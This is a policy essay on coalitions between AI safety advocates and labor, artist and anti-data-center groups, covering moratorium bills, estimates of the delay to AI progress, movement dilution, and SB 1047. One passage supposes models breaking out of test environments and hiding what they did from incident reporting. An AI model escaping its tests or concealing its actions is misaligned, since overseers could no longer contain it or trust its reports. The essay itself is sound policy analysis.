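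Safety groups and these allies have worked together mostly on the safety groups' own issues. Stop the AI Race joined National Nurses United in the October walkout for a freeze on AI. The Future of Life Institute brought union representatives into its Pro-Human AI Declaration. SAG-AFTRA supported SB 1047, a California bill on frontier AI that the Center for AI Safety's political arm co-sponsored. Some artists also support both causes. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt has argued that AI companies should pay people for training data, and he signed the Future of Life Institute's call for a ban on superintelligence.

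Safety groups have seldom supported artists and unions on copyright or jobs in return. Hendrix's list of organizations backing the plaintiffs in the OpenAI case includes no AI safety group. That restraint makes sense if copyright rules do little for safety, and it is close to what Barnett recommended. But it gives unions and artists less reason to help safety groups next time.

The two agendas also remain largely separate in Congress. According to Irwin and colleagues, progressive Democrats have united around moratoriums, worker protections and taxes such as Casar's, while other Democrats have taken up the safety lobby's demands for independent audits of frontier models and limits on chip exports.

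## Does stopping data centers reduce the risk from advanced AI?

Of the demands that progressive Democrats have united around, a data center moratorium seems the most relevant to safety. Unlike a copyright fee or a layoff notice, it might limit how much computing power an AI company can use, and many safety advocates already want such limits. But each ban passed so far covers only one town or state, so AI companies can build elsewhere.

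### From zoning fights to a bill in Congress

Local opposition to data centers grew quickly in 2025. Data Center Watch, which tracks it, counted $98 billion worth of American projects that opponents blocked or delayed between late March and June. In August the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected Project Blue, a huge complex planned for land just outside the city, after residents objected to its use of water and power. The developer kept the site, stayed outside the city limits and switched to a cooling system that needs much less water. That autumn Microsoft gave up a site in Caledonia, Wisconsin, and said it would look for another in the region.

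Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) on March 25. The bill would stop the construction of AI data centers across the country. Work could not "commence or proceed", so developers would have to abandon half-built sites as well as plans for new ones. They also couldn't upgrade existing data centers. The ban would cover any site where a company develops or runs AI models at scale, and any site above 20 megawatts that has the dense server racks or liquid cooling typical of AI.

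The bill sets no end date. The ban would last until Congress passed laws that met a list of conditions and expressly ended it:

- The federal government must approve AI products before release and check that they don't threaten working families, privacy, civil rights or "the future of humanity".
- The country must have policies that prevent AI from displacing workers, and the public must share in the companies' wealth.
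- New data centers must not raise anyone's electricity bill, harm the environment or take subsidies. They must create union jobs, and the communities they affect must be able to reject them.

These conditions are so demanding that the ban could last many years. The bill would also forbid exports of chips and other hardware for AI data centers to any country without comparable laws, which at first would almost certainly mean every country.

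The first condition is the one that safety advocates care about, but it applies only when a company releases a product. A company could still train a dangerous model in an existing data center and use it for its own research without anyone's approval.

Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version in June with nine cosponsors. Her office's summary, in *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), replaces the Senate bill's phrase "the future of humanity" with "long-term economic and social stability", though she also spoke of the "existential harm" that AI poses to society. On the same day, Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, called for a national data center moratorium, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. The bill had little chance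 of passing in that Congress. Its chances improve in January, when Democrats take control of both houses, but President Trump could still veto it.

States moved faster. Maine's legislature passed a statewide data center moratorium, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it. In a letter to the legislature quoted in Built In's *These States Are Slamming the Brakes on Data Centers*, she called a pause appropriate and said she would have signed the bill if it had exempted one project in the town of Jay. In July, New York Governor Kathy Hochul announced a one-year ban on building data centers that use 50 megawatts or more, to give the state time to work out standards for them, as Ars Technica's *New York bans data center construction for a year, rattling AI industry* (2026) reported. In August, Texas Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, told regulators to approve no more data centers until they had audited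 every one waiting to connect to the grid, according to Jones Day's *Texas Pauses Data Center Approvals for Statewide Audit, Stops Short of Ban* (2026).

On November 3, voters sided against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for large developments. The result looks a little less sweeping in the breakdown from *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026). Nine of the 40 measures had no legal force. Only five were full bans, in California, Florida and Ohio, and another twelve were partial bans. Three Maine communities adopted their own six-month bans after the governor's veto. None of the categories Bonatesta lists concerns how companies train or test AI models.

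### Why people object

Public opinion turned against data centers within a year. In August 2025, a poll for Heatmap, a climate news site, found that 43 percent of Americans would support one near them and 42 percent would oppose it. By the summer of 2026, 21 percent were in favor and 71 percent were against, according to the economist Noah Smith in Noahpinion's *Banning data centers would blow up the U.S. economy*. Gallup also found 71 percent opposed, more than the 63 percent who opposed local nuclear plants when that opposition peaked in 2001.

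When Gallup asked people why they opposed data centers, 18 percent named water, 18 percent energy consumption and 15 percent higher utility bills. Heatmap's poll let people answer in their own words, and very few gave reasons like a safety advocate's. Masley concludes that the backlash is mostly about the buildings rather than AI.

He may be drawing too sharp a line. In a Marquette Law School poll that Smith cites, voters called the development of AI bad for society by 65 to 35 percent. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* describes data centers as the physical form of companies that people trust less and less. A zoning hearing is also one of the few places where ordinary people can do anything about those companies. Someone who fears for her job has good reason to complain about water there, because a zoning board can act on that complaint. But there is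 little sign that many of these people are secretly worried about extinction.

The claims about water are mostly wrong at the national level but sometimes right locally. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that American data centers directly used about 17 billion gallons in 2023, which is less than the country uses in two hours. Many data centers cool by evaporation and lose most of the water they take in, although Smith, drawing on Masley, writes that data centers recycle nearly all of it. That is true of closed cooling loops. Google's data centers have used more than a quarter of the water supply in The Dalles, a small city in Oregon.

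The energy claims are better supported. Smith says data centers use more than 7 percent of American electricity. Food & Water Watch's *The Urgent Case Against Data Centers* (2026) warns that they could use 580 terawatt-hours in 2028, or 12 percent of national demand. That is the high end of a range from the same laboratory, and the low end is 325 terawatt-hours. But growth has been fast. Business Standard's *US data centre boom through 2028 will lift power, gas demand* (2026) reports a Goldman Sachs estimate that data centers caused more than a third of the growth in American power demand this year.

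Whether data centers raise household bills depends on who pays for the new power plants and lines. A large new customer can lower everyone's rates by sharing the cost of the existing grid, or raise them by forcing the utility to build more. On the PJM grid, which serves 13 states and Washington, D.C., the independent market monitor blamed data centers for $9.3 billion in extra costs in one year.

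### Where blocked projects go

A town that keeps out a data center may spare itself noise and pollution, but it probably won't slow AI, because the developer usually has other sites in mind. Goldman Sachs Research notes that developers often apply in several regions at once and go ahead only with the best site. Brian Strawberry, an economist quoted in EC&M's *The Rising Challenge of Moratoriums on Data Center Construction and Industry Adaptation*, expects data centers to "get built no matter what", with bans deciding only "where and on what terms". Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* reports that the bans were holding up 2.3 gigawatts of capacity, equal to about 6 percent of the 38 gigawatts due to open in 2027.

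Many of the data centers that opponents defeat might never have been built anyway, because developers may be proposing far more than they will build. Requests to connect to the Texas grid add up to about 474 gigawatts, more than five times the grid's record demand, and data centers account for roughly 90 percent of new requests. Utility Dive reports that the research firm BNEF expected only about 8 gigawatts of new data centers to open on that grid through 2030.

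Frontier training is even harder for local opponents to affect. Masley thinks it happens at perhaps a dozen campuses, and he knows of no local ban that has stopped one. Training mostly needs power and empty land, so companies can put these campuses far from people who would object. The exception he gives is Colossus, which xAI built in Memphis. Brookings reports that residents there began monitoring the pollution themselves and that the NAACP sued xAI. A lawsuit that cut power to a campus like this could slow frontier AI more than many zoning votes would.

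Even then, a company could build elsewhere. xAI finished its Colossus data center in 122 days, but Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* calls that speed astonishing and estimates that very large data centers usually take one to three years. Larger training runs can be hosted at fewer sites, and those sites take longer to replace.

None of the bans has shut down computers that were already running. A company short of capacity can serve fewer customers and give the machines to its researchers. Masley therefore expects restrictions to make AI slower and more expensive for the public, while the training runs that worry him continue. He calls this a bad trade because people would see less of what the models can do as they improved.

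The line between using AI and developing it has become less clear. AI companies now run large numbers of AI agents to write code and carry out experiments, and much of the computing power for reinforcement learning goes into running the model rather than adjusting it. Much of this work can run in ordinary data centers spread over many sites, so a shortage of data centers could slow AI research as well as chatbots. It would also reduce the companies' revenue, which they need to fund the next training run.

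### From a few hours to a few months

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, estimates that a one-year ban in one state would delay AI progress by about 5 to 10 hours. Masley, who cites the estimate without explaining how it was calculated, says it assumes nobody builds the blocked data centers elsewhere. Somebody probably would, so the actual delay would be shorter.

A rough calculation gives a similar answer, though Narayanan may have reached his differently. If a state would have hosted 1 percent of the capacity that companies add in a year, losing it sets them back by 1 percent of a year, or about 88 hours. If only a tenth of that setback reaches frontier development, because better algorithms drive much of the progress and companies protect their most important projects, the delay is about 9 hours. For a state that would have hosted 15 percent, the delay is five or six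 days.

Goldman Sachs has suggested the effect could be much larger. The morning after the midterms, the bank warned that short-term data center moratoriums could affect about 45 percent of the planned growth in American capacity (quoted in Hashim, 2026, *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*). Democrats had just won the governorships of Texas and Georgia, two of the main places where companies want to build.

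In October the bank expected the United States to have 64 gigawatts of data centers at the end of 2026 and 90 a year later, according to Eastmoney's Chinese-language report *美国数据中心抵制声浪愈演愈烈* (2026). In November it said that another 52 gigawatts could open in 2028. A data center typically takes 18 to 24 months to build once it has permits, so a freeze on permits in early 2027 would mostly reduce what opens in late 2028 and after. Forty-five percent of 52 gigawatts is about 23 gigawatts, more than a third of the capacity the bank expected at the end of 2026.

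The delay to AI is harder to work out because "affect" could mean anything from a few weeks' wait to cancellation. The table starts with the most severe reading of a one-year ban, that every affected project waits the full year, and adds one assumption at a time.

| Assumption added | Delay |
|---|---|
| 45 percent of growth stops for a year | 5.4 months |
| Developers build half of the blocked capacity elsewhere | 2.7 months |
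| Half of AI progress depends on new computing power | About 6 weeks |
| Companies protect frontier work, which bears a fifth of the shortage | About 8 days |

All the assumptions below the first row are guesses. A reader who doubts that companies can shift computers between tasks so easily can use the six-week estimate. But even eight days is 20 to 40 times Narayanan's estimate for a single state, so it matters a great deal whether states act alone or together.

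Investors may slow construction more than voters do. MacCarthy and Klaus (2026), in *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers*, cite an October estimate by the research firm Gartner that the industry will spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030 and earn only $3.6 trillion from it. If lenders and shareholders lose patience, some of the data centers in Goldman's 45 percent would go unbuilt even without a ban. Ordinary delays are also common. Goldman's researchers found that only about 72 percent of data centers due to open within a year opened on time.

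American computing power would keep growing in this scenario. If the country lost 45 percent of the growth planned for 2028, it would still have about 119 gigawatts at the end of that year, up from 90, and newer chips would do more computing per gigawatt.

### What a national ban might do

Sanders's bill, by contrast, would stop data center growth across the whole country until Congress passed the laws it requires. In spring 2026 a forecaster used the AI Futures Model, a mathematical model of AI progress, to test a complete halt in computing growth. Without a halt, the model predicted that AI would be able to automate all coding in 2030. If computing power for research and training stopped growing at the start of 2027, the date moved to 2039. If it stopped growing at the start of 2029, the delay was only about a year, because companies would already have much of the computing power they needed.

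These numbers are only as reliable as the model, and they apply to a halt by every leading developer. An American ban would come close to that only if companies couldn't build the same data centers in Canada or the Gulf, which is why the export controls in Sanders's bill matter so much. Their effect would depend largely on whether they covered chips shipped directly from a factory in Taiwan to another country.

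Masley thinks the backlash so far has been neutral to somewhat harmful for safety, but he puts a national data center moratorium combined with strict export controls "within the window of possibly good governance of AI". Without that combination, he sees mostly drawbacks. Politicians who have backed a ban can claim to have dealt with AI, so anyone who later proposes rules for frontier models has to persuade them to take up a second AI bill. Opposition to huge campuses could also push companies toward many smaller sites, making it harder for governments to see where frontier training happens.

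Other safety advocates doubted even Sanders's national freeze on construction. They expected companies to spend the freeze getting more out of their existing computers and preparing power supplies for when it ended, so a year-long freeze might delay frontier AI by only a few months. They also questioned how useful those months would be, since a freeze doesn't require companies to do safety research, and noted that China would keep building. Most of them would prefer a treaty against superintelligence, with inspectors who monitor data centers.

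The objection about China is weaker if the freeze is short. By one estimate, the United States had about five times as much computing power as China in mid-2025, so it could stop building data centers for some time before losing its lead. Supporters add that a ban would show other governments, and people deciding whether to work at AI companies, that the United States was serious about stopping. The bill might have some of that effect even if it failed. Some of its critics hoped it would make a pause respectable to discuss without becoming law.

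### Moratoriums as leverage

The best argument for Sanders's bill may be that it would change what AI companies want from Congress. At present, they can build data centers without a law on frontier models, and they usually lobby against AI laws. Under the ban, they could not build until Congress passed such a law, so they would have to lobby for it.

They would lobby for the weakest law that ended the ban. A later Congress could drop the bill's conditions, and the approval requirement for dangerous models would be one item in a negotiation that also covered electricity bills, wages and subsidies. A senator under pressure from a utility and a union might give up that requirement first.

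On the left, Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* (2026) opposes moratoriums for a different reason. It calls blocking data centers "a tempting shortcut" and argues that the real challenge is to build democratic oversight of how AI develops. Brookings also prefers oversight to a moratorium. Both disagree with Sanders partly about order, since he would use the ban to get the oversight. His approach is more plausible in Congress than in a state capital. A governor who holds up a data center can win cheaper electricity or quieter fans for the neighbors, but the developer can move to another state rather than let anyone inspect its models.

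Some safety advocates would accept parts of a data center moratorium in return for a say in its terms. One imagined asking a relative on a county commission to add a clause to the county's ban that would forbid AI companies from offering untested models there. The county almost certainly couldn't enforce the clause, but the advocate hoped people would argue about it and start to wonder what an untested model is. A similar clause in a ballot measure would reach more people, but many states limit each measure to a single subject, and most voters would probably notice only the part about data centers.

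The same bargain makes more sense in Congress. Safety groups could offer to support Sanders's bill if he extended its approval requirement from products companies release to models they train and use internally. From a safety advocate's point of view, that would close the bill's largest gap, and nurses and environmentalists wouldn't have to give up anything.

### Unions on both sides

Supporting a data center moratorium might hurt safety groups, because the issue sets unions against each other. Unionized nurses and professors back a federal ban, but members of construction unions build data centers, and their employers have come to depend on the work. EC&M reports that data centers have filled the gap left by weak demand for other kinds of building, and quotes the head of a contractors' association who warns that the more communities restrict them, the more construction growth will slow or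 even reverse. Smith thinks limits on AI's use of resources would be wise in the long run, but fears that a sudden national ban would remove the main thing keeping the American economy growing.

Sanders's bill includes provisions meant to win over the building trades. Companies that build data centers after the ban would have to pay prevailing wages, train apprentices and use project labor agreements, which set terms with unions before work begins. But these benefits would arrive only when the ban ends, so an electrician who wires data centers in Ohio would lose the work immediately and might wait years for the better contract.

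A safety group that campaigns for the ban therefore has to oppose the building trades on an issue that affects their members' pay. Campaigning for a law that requires testing of frontier models wouldn't create that conflict, because the law would put no electricians out of work. A group that had stayed out of the construction fight could ask both the nurses and the electricians to support the law.

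## Does a broad alliance push catastrophic risk off the agenda?

When Sanders's data center bill reached the House, the summary from Ocasio-Cortez's office left out the phrase "the future of humanity". One missing phrase is weak evidence, but it is a small example of dilution, in which a coalition loses its focus on catastrophic risk as its members' other aims take priority.

Leicht's September 2025 essay *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* gives the fullest explanation of why dilution might happen. The essay is about a mass movement rather than an alliance between organizations, but Leicht thinks such a movement would have to recruit people who worry about jobs, the environment, inequality or big technology companies, because complicated arguments about losing control of AI will never draw large crowds to protests.

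### How a movement drifts

In Leicht's account, people who join a movement commit to a vague idea and some specific demands, and they judge the movement by whether it wins those demands. This makes the demands hard to change, because members feel betrayed when leaders drop one, and arguments over a new direction can split the group. Many movements can tolerate this because their demands stay useful for a long time. For example, workers wanted an eight-hour day in 1880 and still wanted one in 1910.

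Useful AI safety policy goes out of date fairly quickly. Leicht lists several things that keep changing, including how good Chinese models are, how companies divide computing power between training and running models, and how much of a model's ability comes from the later stages of training. His examples of outdated demands are a pause at the level of GPT-4 and a limit on training runs of around 10^25 operations.

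That number is roughly the amount of calculation that went into GPT-4, and the European Union's AI Act uses it to decide which models to presume risky. Suppose a movement had formed in 2023 to ban anything larger. By 2025 companies had released dozens of larger models, so the movement would have been asking governments to withdraw products that millions of people used daily. A company could also have built a more capable system without exceeding the limit, by training a smaller model more efficiently or running it for longer on each problem.

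Leicht may be asking too much of ordinary members, though. Most union members don't read every draft of a contract because they trust their negotiators to do it. A movement could likewise demand a strong regulator and let the regulator's staff set the numerical limits. American law requires the Environmental Protection Agency to review its limits on common air pollutants every five years, without the need for new protests. The European Commission can already change the 10^25 threshold without a new act.

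It helps that scientists can measure whether the air is getting cleaner. Leicht argues that AI safety has no such measure. Road safety campaigners can move from seat belts to car design to speed limits without anyone accusing them of abandoning the cause, because everyone can check whether fewer people are dying on the roads. But nobody can measure whether the chance of extinction has fallen from 10 percent to 9. Some apparent victories may be setbacks. If a company stopped releasing its most advanced models and used them only internally, protesters might celebrate, but the company could be using them to build more dangerous models that few outsiders could examine.

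Many safety advocates want companies to report serious incidents, and those reports could eventually provide a rough measure of progress. If models broke out of their test environments 40 times one year and 15 times the next, campaigners could cite the drop. But the number could also fall because models had become better at hiding what they did, so it would be less reliable than a count of road deaths.

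Politicians can make the drift worse. A movement offers a senator its supporters' backing in return for the right vote. Suppose a senator gets 10,000 calls about AI and must choose between a bill that requires labels on AI-generated advertisements and one that requires outside testing of frontier models. AI companies would fight the testing bill much harder. If the callers would be equally grateful for either, the senator will probably choose the labels. Leicht argues that many policies satisfy people who want "AI regulation" while doing little for safety, and that a vague movement gives politicians no reason to prefer the ones that do more.

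Campaign groups commonly deal with this by grading legislators on particular votes and sending the grades to their members. This works best when members trust one organization to do the grading. In a coalition of unions, parents and environmentalists, each group would send out its own grades, and the senator who voted for the labels might get an A from most of them.

In the last step of Leicht's argument, other causes take over the safety movement. Hostility to corporations, worries about bias and concern for the environment are all close to the safety agenda and easier to campaign on. When leaders can't explain what safety requires this month, members turn to causes that are easier to explain, and the movement becomes "an everything bagel of populist commitments". He expects the 2028 elections to add to the pressure.

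Humans First has come closest to this path by turning to data center protests. But Amy Kremer, who had her own politics and supporters, was already leading it by then, so its members didn't have to pull it away from leaders who were trying to keep it focused on safety.

### The Brexit comparison

Leicht's main historical example is the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union. It united people who disliked the EU for very different reasons behind one demand, and it won the 2016 referendum. But he argues that nobody could have easily moved those people to another issue, and he cites the weak results of the UK Independence Party in the following years. He thinks AI safety is in a worse position because it has no single demand as ambitious as leaving the EU. Its recent campaigns have been for modest measures such as transparency rules and whistleblower protection, which don't excite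 crowds.

UKIP's vote fell from nearly 13 percent in 2015 to under 2 percent in 2017, after Britain had voted to leave the EU, the party's main demand. Safety advocates would have little to regret if their movement fell apart after a similar win. UKIP's voters also proved easier to move to another issue than Leicht suggests. Reform UK, led by former UKIP leader Nigel Farage, won 14 percent of the vote in 2024 after campaigning mainly on immigration.

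Safety advocates do have ambitious demands. The Future of Life Institute wants a ban on superintelligence, and PauseAI wants to halt frontier development worldwide. PauseAI's demand won't go out of date as quickly as the ones Leicht criticizes, because it isn't tied to a particular model or amount of computing power. PauseAI asks for the halt to last until people know how to develop AI safely and under democratic control.

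The Brexit campaign shows another risk of a demand like this. Leave voters agreed on leaving but not on what should follow, and Parliament spent more than three years arguing over the terms. A coalition that won a pause would have to agree on when to end it. Safety researchers might want proof that they could control a more powerful model, whereas illustrators might be satisfied once companies had paid them. "Democratic control" could mean a treaty to one member and public ownership to another. Sanders's bill, with its long list of conditions for ending the ban, has the same problem.

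Movements can also change their demands more successfully than Leicht allows. Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI UK, told Transformer that he takes hope from the British campaign against slavery. Its London committee, founded in 1787, set out to end the slave trade rather than slavery itself. Parliament banned the trade in 1807, and campaigners later demanded full emancipation. Leicht would point out that they had an advantage, because anyone could see that people were still enslaved. The process also took about half a century, far longer than safety advocates expect to have.

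### Who owns the name "AI safety"?

In a January 2025 essay in Palladium magazine, Landau-Taylor describes how people who feared extinction from AI twice lost the name of their cause to other groups. They first called it "AI safety", but groups with smaller worries, such as misinformation and biased algorithms, began using the name for their own causes. Landau-Taylor thinks these groups wanted some of the authority that the people who feared extinction had from their more sophisticated arguments and the support of famous scientists. Instead of fighting over the name, its original users switched to "AI alignment", and other groups took up that name too. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer who did most to start the movement, then proposed "AI Notkilleveryoneism", which other groups were unlikely to want, but his own side didn't want it either.

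The change was probably less deliberate than this account makes it sound. Engineers and parents used the word "safety" long before anyone worried about superintelligence, and a researcher who studies whether software misdiagnoses patients can use it as legitimately as anyone. AI companies also helped blur its meaning by applying it to a chatbot's refusal to write something offensive.

The confusion still causes problems. A legislator can vote for an "AI safety" bill about chatbots and children and believe she has done what safety researchers asked. The British government found the word "safety" too broad for its purposes, and in February 2025 it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would not work on bias or free speech.

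But safety advocates lost control of the word "safety" without joining any coalition. Keeping away from other critics therefore doesn't protect the safety agenda from dilution, because those critics and the politicians who court them can use its language anyway. A formal alliance might even help if its members had to define "safety" in writing before signing.

### Does extinction risk have a place to lose?

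A broad alliance can dilute attention to catastrophic risk only if people are already discussing that risk. In the Seismic poll, the public ranks extinction last among its worries about AI, so Transformer suggests that safety advocates may need to join other causes to get their concern considered at all. Alex McCoy, who argued for such a coalition in Transformer, thinks people who protest about jobs or surveillance are responding to what they feel now. "It doesn't mean that they don't believe in Skynet," he said, referring to the AI that tries to wipe out humanity in the *Terminator* films.

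McCoy is right that safety advocates have little public enthusiasm to lose, but the public's low ranking of catastrophic risk also suggests that a coalition may drop it when it has to compromise. For example, a teachers' union, a parents' group and a small safety organization might agree on a four-part bill, and a committee chair might offer to pass three of the parts. If the union and the parents' group choose which part to give up, they will probably choose the testing of frontier models, because few of their members would notice.

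The safety organization would need to offer its allies something they want. This might be money, since the safety side spent heavily on the 2026 elections, or experts who could help a union understand how the next models will affect its members' jobs. The organization could also ask its allies to agree in advance not to support the bill without the testing requirement, but a large union has little reason to promise this to an organization with a dozen employees unless that organization has already helped it.

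### One demand, many reasons

PauseAI US tries to prevent dilution by requiring members, whatever their worries about AI, to accept its solution: "Don't build powerful AI systems until we know how to keep them safe." Its members have included artists angry about copyright, actors who want to protect their digital likenesses and diplomats worried about inequality between rich and poor countries.

The rule selects people by what they want done rather than by what they fear. Suppose an actor joins PauseAI US because studios might copy his face, and Congress then bans unauthorized digital replicas. He may lose interest and leave, but the group's demand would stay the same. In an ordinary coalition, the actor's union would have had its own item on the shared list of demands and might have given up the pause to get it.

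This wouldn't suit a group that wanted more modest laws. Artists and actors have their own reasons to support a pause, but outside testing for dangerous capabilities would do almost nothing for them, so few would join a group that asked only for such testing.

PauseAI, a separate organization, has answered the charge that a mass movement will drift or turn against AI in general. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, it concedes that this could happen to a movement that didn't plan for it, and says that it organizes around a pause because a movement needs one clear demand. It also expects its supporters to help pass any serious safety policy, even one that falls short of a pause. That seems less certain, because someone who has marched to stop frontier development might call her representative about a testing law, or might see the law as permission for that development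 to continue.

Nobody has tried the membership rule on a large scale. *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, a fundraising post, reports that PauseAI US has a staff of three and a projected yearly budget of $440,000. A small group can explain to new members what they are signing up for, but that would be much harder with 100,000 people who joined after a wave of layoffs.

### Experiments with climate policy

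Climate campaigners have argued for years about whether to combine their cause with others. The best-known attempt is the Green New Deal, which combines cuts in carbon emissions with promises about jobs, wages, housing and health care. *Combining climate, economic, and social policy builds public support for climate action* (Bergquist, Mildenberger and Stokes, 2020) tested whether such additions make climate policy more popular.

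They used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between two packages with randomly chosen features. From thousands of these choices, researchers can estimate how much each feature adds to a package's chance of being chosen. In the summer of 2019, 2,476 Americans each compared three pairs of packages, for a total of 14,856 packages. The packages differed in their social program, economic program, carbon tax, cost to households, government spending and political sponsors. The table shows some of the results, comparing each added program with having no such program and each energy cost with an increase of $10 a month.

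| Feature of the climate package | Change in support (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Job guarantee | +12 |
| Affordable housing | +11 |
| Unionized clean energy jobs | +10 |
| $15 minimum wage | +9 |
| Free college tuition | +8 |
| Government-run health insurance | +7 |
| Retraining for fossil fuel workers | +6 |
| Energy bills rise by $35 a month | −12 |
| Energy bills rise by $55 a month | −21 |

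Every added program increased overall support. Free college and government health insurance lowered support among Republicans, but raised it among Democrats enough to make up for the loss. Republicans were indifferent to affordable housing and the minimum wage.

A second experiment with the same people varied the climate policies themselves. Requiring utilities to produce clean electricity raised support by 10 or 11 points, about as much as the most popular social programs had. A campaigner could therefore gain about as much by choosing a more popular climate policy as by adding someone else's cause.

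These results don't tell us much about dilution. People had to pick one of the two packages, so someone who wanted cheaper housing but didn't care about the climate would have counted as a supporter of a climate package that included a housing program. The packages also couldn't be split, whereas Congress could pass the housing program and drop the carbon tax.

*Neutral and negative effects of policy bundling on support for decarbonization* (Marshall, Anderson and colleagues, 2024) reports a later, less encouraging experiment, in which 2,521 American adults rated four climate policies. Some people saw the policies alone, while others saw each one paired with another measure. No pairing raised support. On a scale from 0 to 1, adding a social justice measure lowered support by 0.05, and adding a pause on new environmental regulations, meant to please conservatives, lowered it by 0.08. Adding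 infrastructure or economic redistribution measures made no significant difference. In both pairings that lowered support, it fell among people on one side of politics, and people on the other side didn't make up the loss.

The redistribution measures were similar to the additions that had worked in the first experiment. The results may differ because of how the researchers asked. People who must choose between two packages look for what they like best, whereas people who rate a single package can mark it down for anything they dislike. Rating a single package is closer to how they would judge a bill in the news. Fesenfeld (2022), in *Effects of policy design complexity on public support for climate policy*, found that combining popular measures with unpopular ones can raise support, but that people pay special attention to the costly parts of a complex package.

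Marshall and colleagues point out that legislators often combine policies to win each other's votes rather than the public's. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 combined large investments in clean energy with provisions for oil and gas producers, which helped bring in Senator Joe Manchin. The act may be a better model for a safety group than the Green New Deal, because the group would need to add only what a particular senator wanted.

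The climate results apply better to some AI policies than to others. A carbon tax raises household bills, so its supporters have good reason to offer something in return. Testing a few frontier models would have no noticeable cost for most households. Adding a job guarantee to a testing bill would make the bill far more expensive and give people who don't object to testing a reason to oppose it. A pause in frontier development is more like a carbon tax, because people could lose jobs, savings and products they use, so its supporters might need to offer them something.

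### The Sierra Club

The Sierra Club, one of America's oldest environmental groups, added causes and then lost support, as Fahrenthold and Brown (2025) reported in the New York Times article *Sierra Club Embraced Social Justice. Then It Tore Itself Apart*. Donations surged during Donald Trump's first term, and the club's leaders used the opportunity to take up racial justice, labor rights, gay rights and immigrant rights. In 2019 one director, Jim Dougherty, objected to a budget that assigned the equivalent of 108 full-time employees to equity work, most of them existing staff with new duties. He counted two employees working to protect the Arctic refuge from Trump. No other board member agreed with him.

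By 2022 the club had exhausted its finances. By August 2025 it had 1.5 million "champions", its term for its broad group of supporters, about 60 percent fewer than at its peak in 2019. It also had 27 percent fewer dues-paying members than at the start of 2021. When Trump returned to office promising to undo environmental rules, the club did not get the surge of support it got the first time.

The new causes were probably not the only reason for the decline. The club's labor costs were on course to double between 2016 and 2024, partly because of higher salaries and health care costs. Environmental groups also tend to raise less money when a friendlier president takes office, as one did in January 2021. The club says it cut back on recruiting casual supporters, but it did so in 2023, after most of the decline.

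Legal Planet's *What the Hell Happened To The Sierra Club?* (2025) blames the club's staff, who were further left than its founders and supporters, and like-minded people's tendency to push each other toward stronger views. One commenter disagreed and thought the real problem was loss of focus, since the staff could have become more radical about the environment itself. A current member replied that the local chapters were still doing valuable work on climate, pollution and wildlife.

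Olzak and Johnson (2018), in *The Risk of Occupying a Broad Niche for Environmental Social Movement Organizations*, followed many environmental groups over time and found that those working on several distant issues were significantly more likely to disband than specialized ones. They argue that specialized groups can more easily explain their purpose. Another possible explanation is that some groups took on new issues to raise money because they were already struggling. Young groups were also more likely to fail than established ones, and most AI safety groups are only a few years old.

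This evidence is about single organizations that take on many causes. It is a good reason for a safety group not to hire a copyright team or write a housing policy, but a much weaker argument against joining nurses for one march and then going back to its own work. No ally forced the Sierra Club's leaders to take on their new causes, so a safety group could make the same mistake without joining a coalition.

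Leicht's own alternative fits these findings fairly well. He prefers many narrow organizations, each speaking for one group about one kind of problem, such as workers on jobs or artists on copyright. His model is the youth group Encode, which has campaigned for laws against AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. A narrow group has no broad platform for other causes to take over. But a legislator who has passed a law on abuse images may still feel that AI is dealt with, so someone has to keep asking for the testing law. Encode does this itself because it also campaigns for rules on frontier models, but an organization of illustrators or truck drivers would have much less reason to keep asking.

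## What have mixed coalitions won and lost in legislation?

Some people who criticize AI for reasons other than safety have kept asking for a safety law after winning laws of their own. In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two bills to protect actors from digital replicas. A week later, Hollywood actors urged him to sign a bill on frontier AI models, but he vetoed it.

### SB 1047

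The vetoed bill, SB 1047, was the first serious attempt by an American state to prevent catastrophes from AI. State Senator Scott Wiener wrote it to cover the most expensive models. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, hire outside auditors, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass deaths or comparable damage.

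The bill's sponsors had different interests. The Center for AI Safety's political arm and the youth group Encode wanted the safety rules. Economic Security California Action, which campaigns against concentrated economic power, also wanted CalCompute, a public computing service that the bill would have created. The group lamented the loss of both in its press release, *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024).

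Other groups supported the bill even though it didn't address their main concerns. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the National Organization for Women (NOW) wrote to Newsom, and more than 120 actors and producers signed a letter of their own, according to NOW's *Hollywood A-listers are joining the fight over a California AI bill*. The Verge's *Actors union and women's groups push Gavin Newsom to sign AI safety bill* (2024) reported that these groups seemed to see strategic value in joining. NOW's president, Christian Nunes, considered the bill part of a larger effort to hold big technology companies accountable. She argued that an AI disaster would hurt women and other vulnerable groups most. She also reminded Newsom that women had voted for him partly because he had stood up to lobbyists on issues such as equal pay, a point that a safety group could not have made on its own behalf.

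SAG-AFTRA got most of what it wanted in September 2024. On September 17, Newsom signed the two bills on digital replicas at the union's headquarters (Inquirer, *Newsom signs bills to protect Hollywood actors from AI*, 2024). The union had also joined a letter asking him to sign a bill requiring developers to disclose information about their training data (Transparency Coalition, 2024). He signed that bill too, but vetoed SB 1047 on September 29.

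The actors sent their letter between the first signing and the veto. They thanked Newsom for the replica laws and argued that SB 1047 would protect everyone, not just artists. They still supported the safety bill after getting their own, but by then they had little left to bargain with. Signing their bills probably made the veto easier for Newsom, because his office could announce on the same day that he had signed 17 other AI bills in a month, though nothing suggests that he signed them for that purpose.

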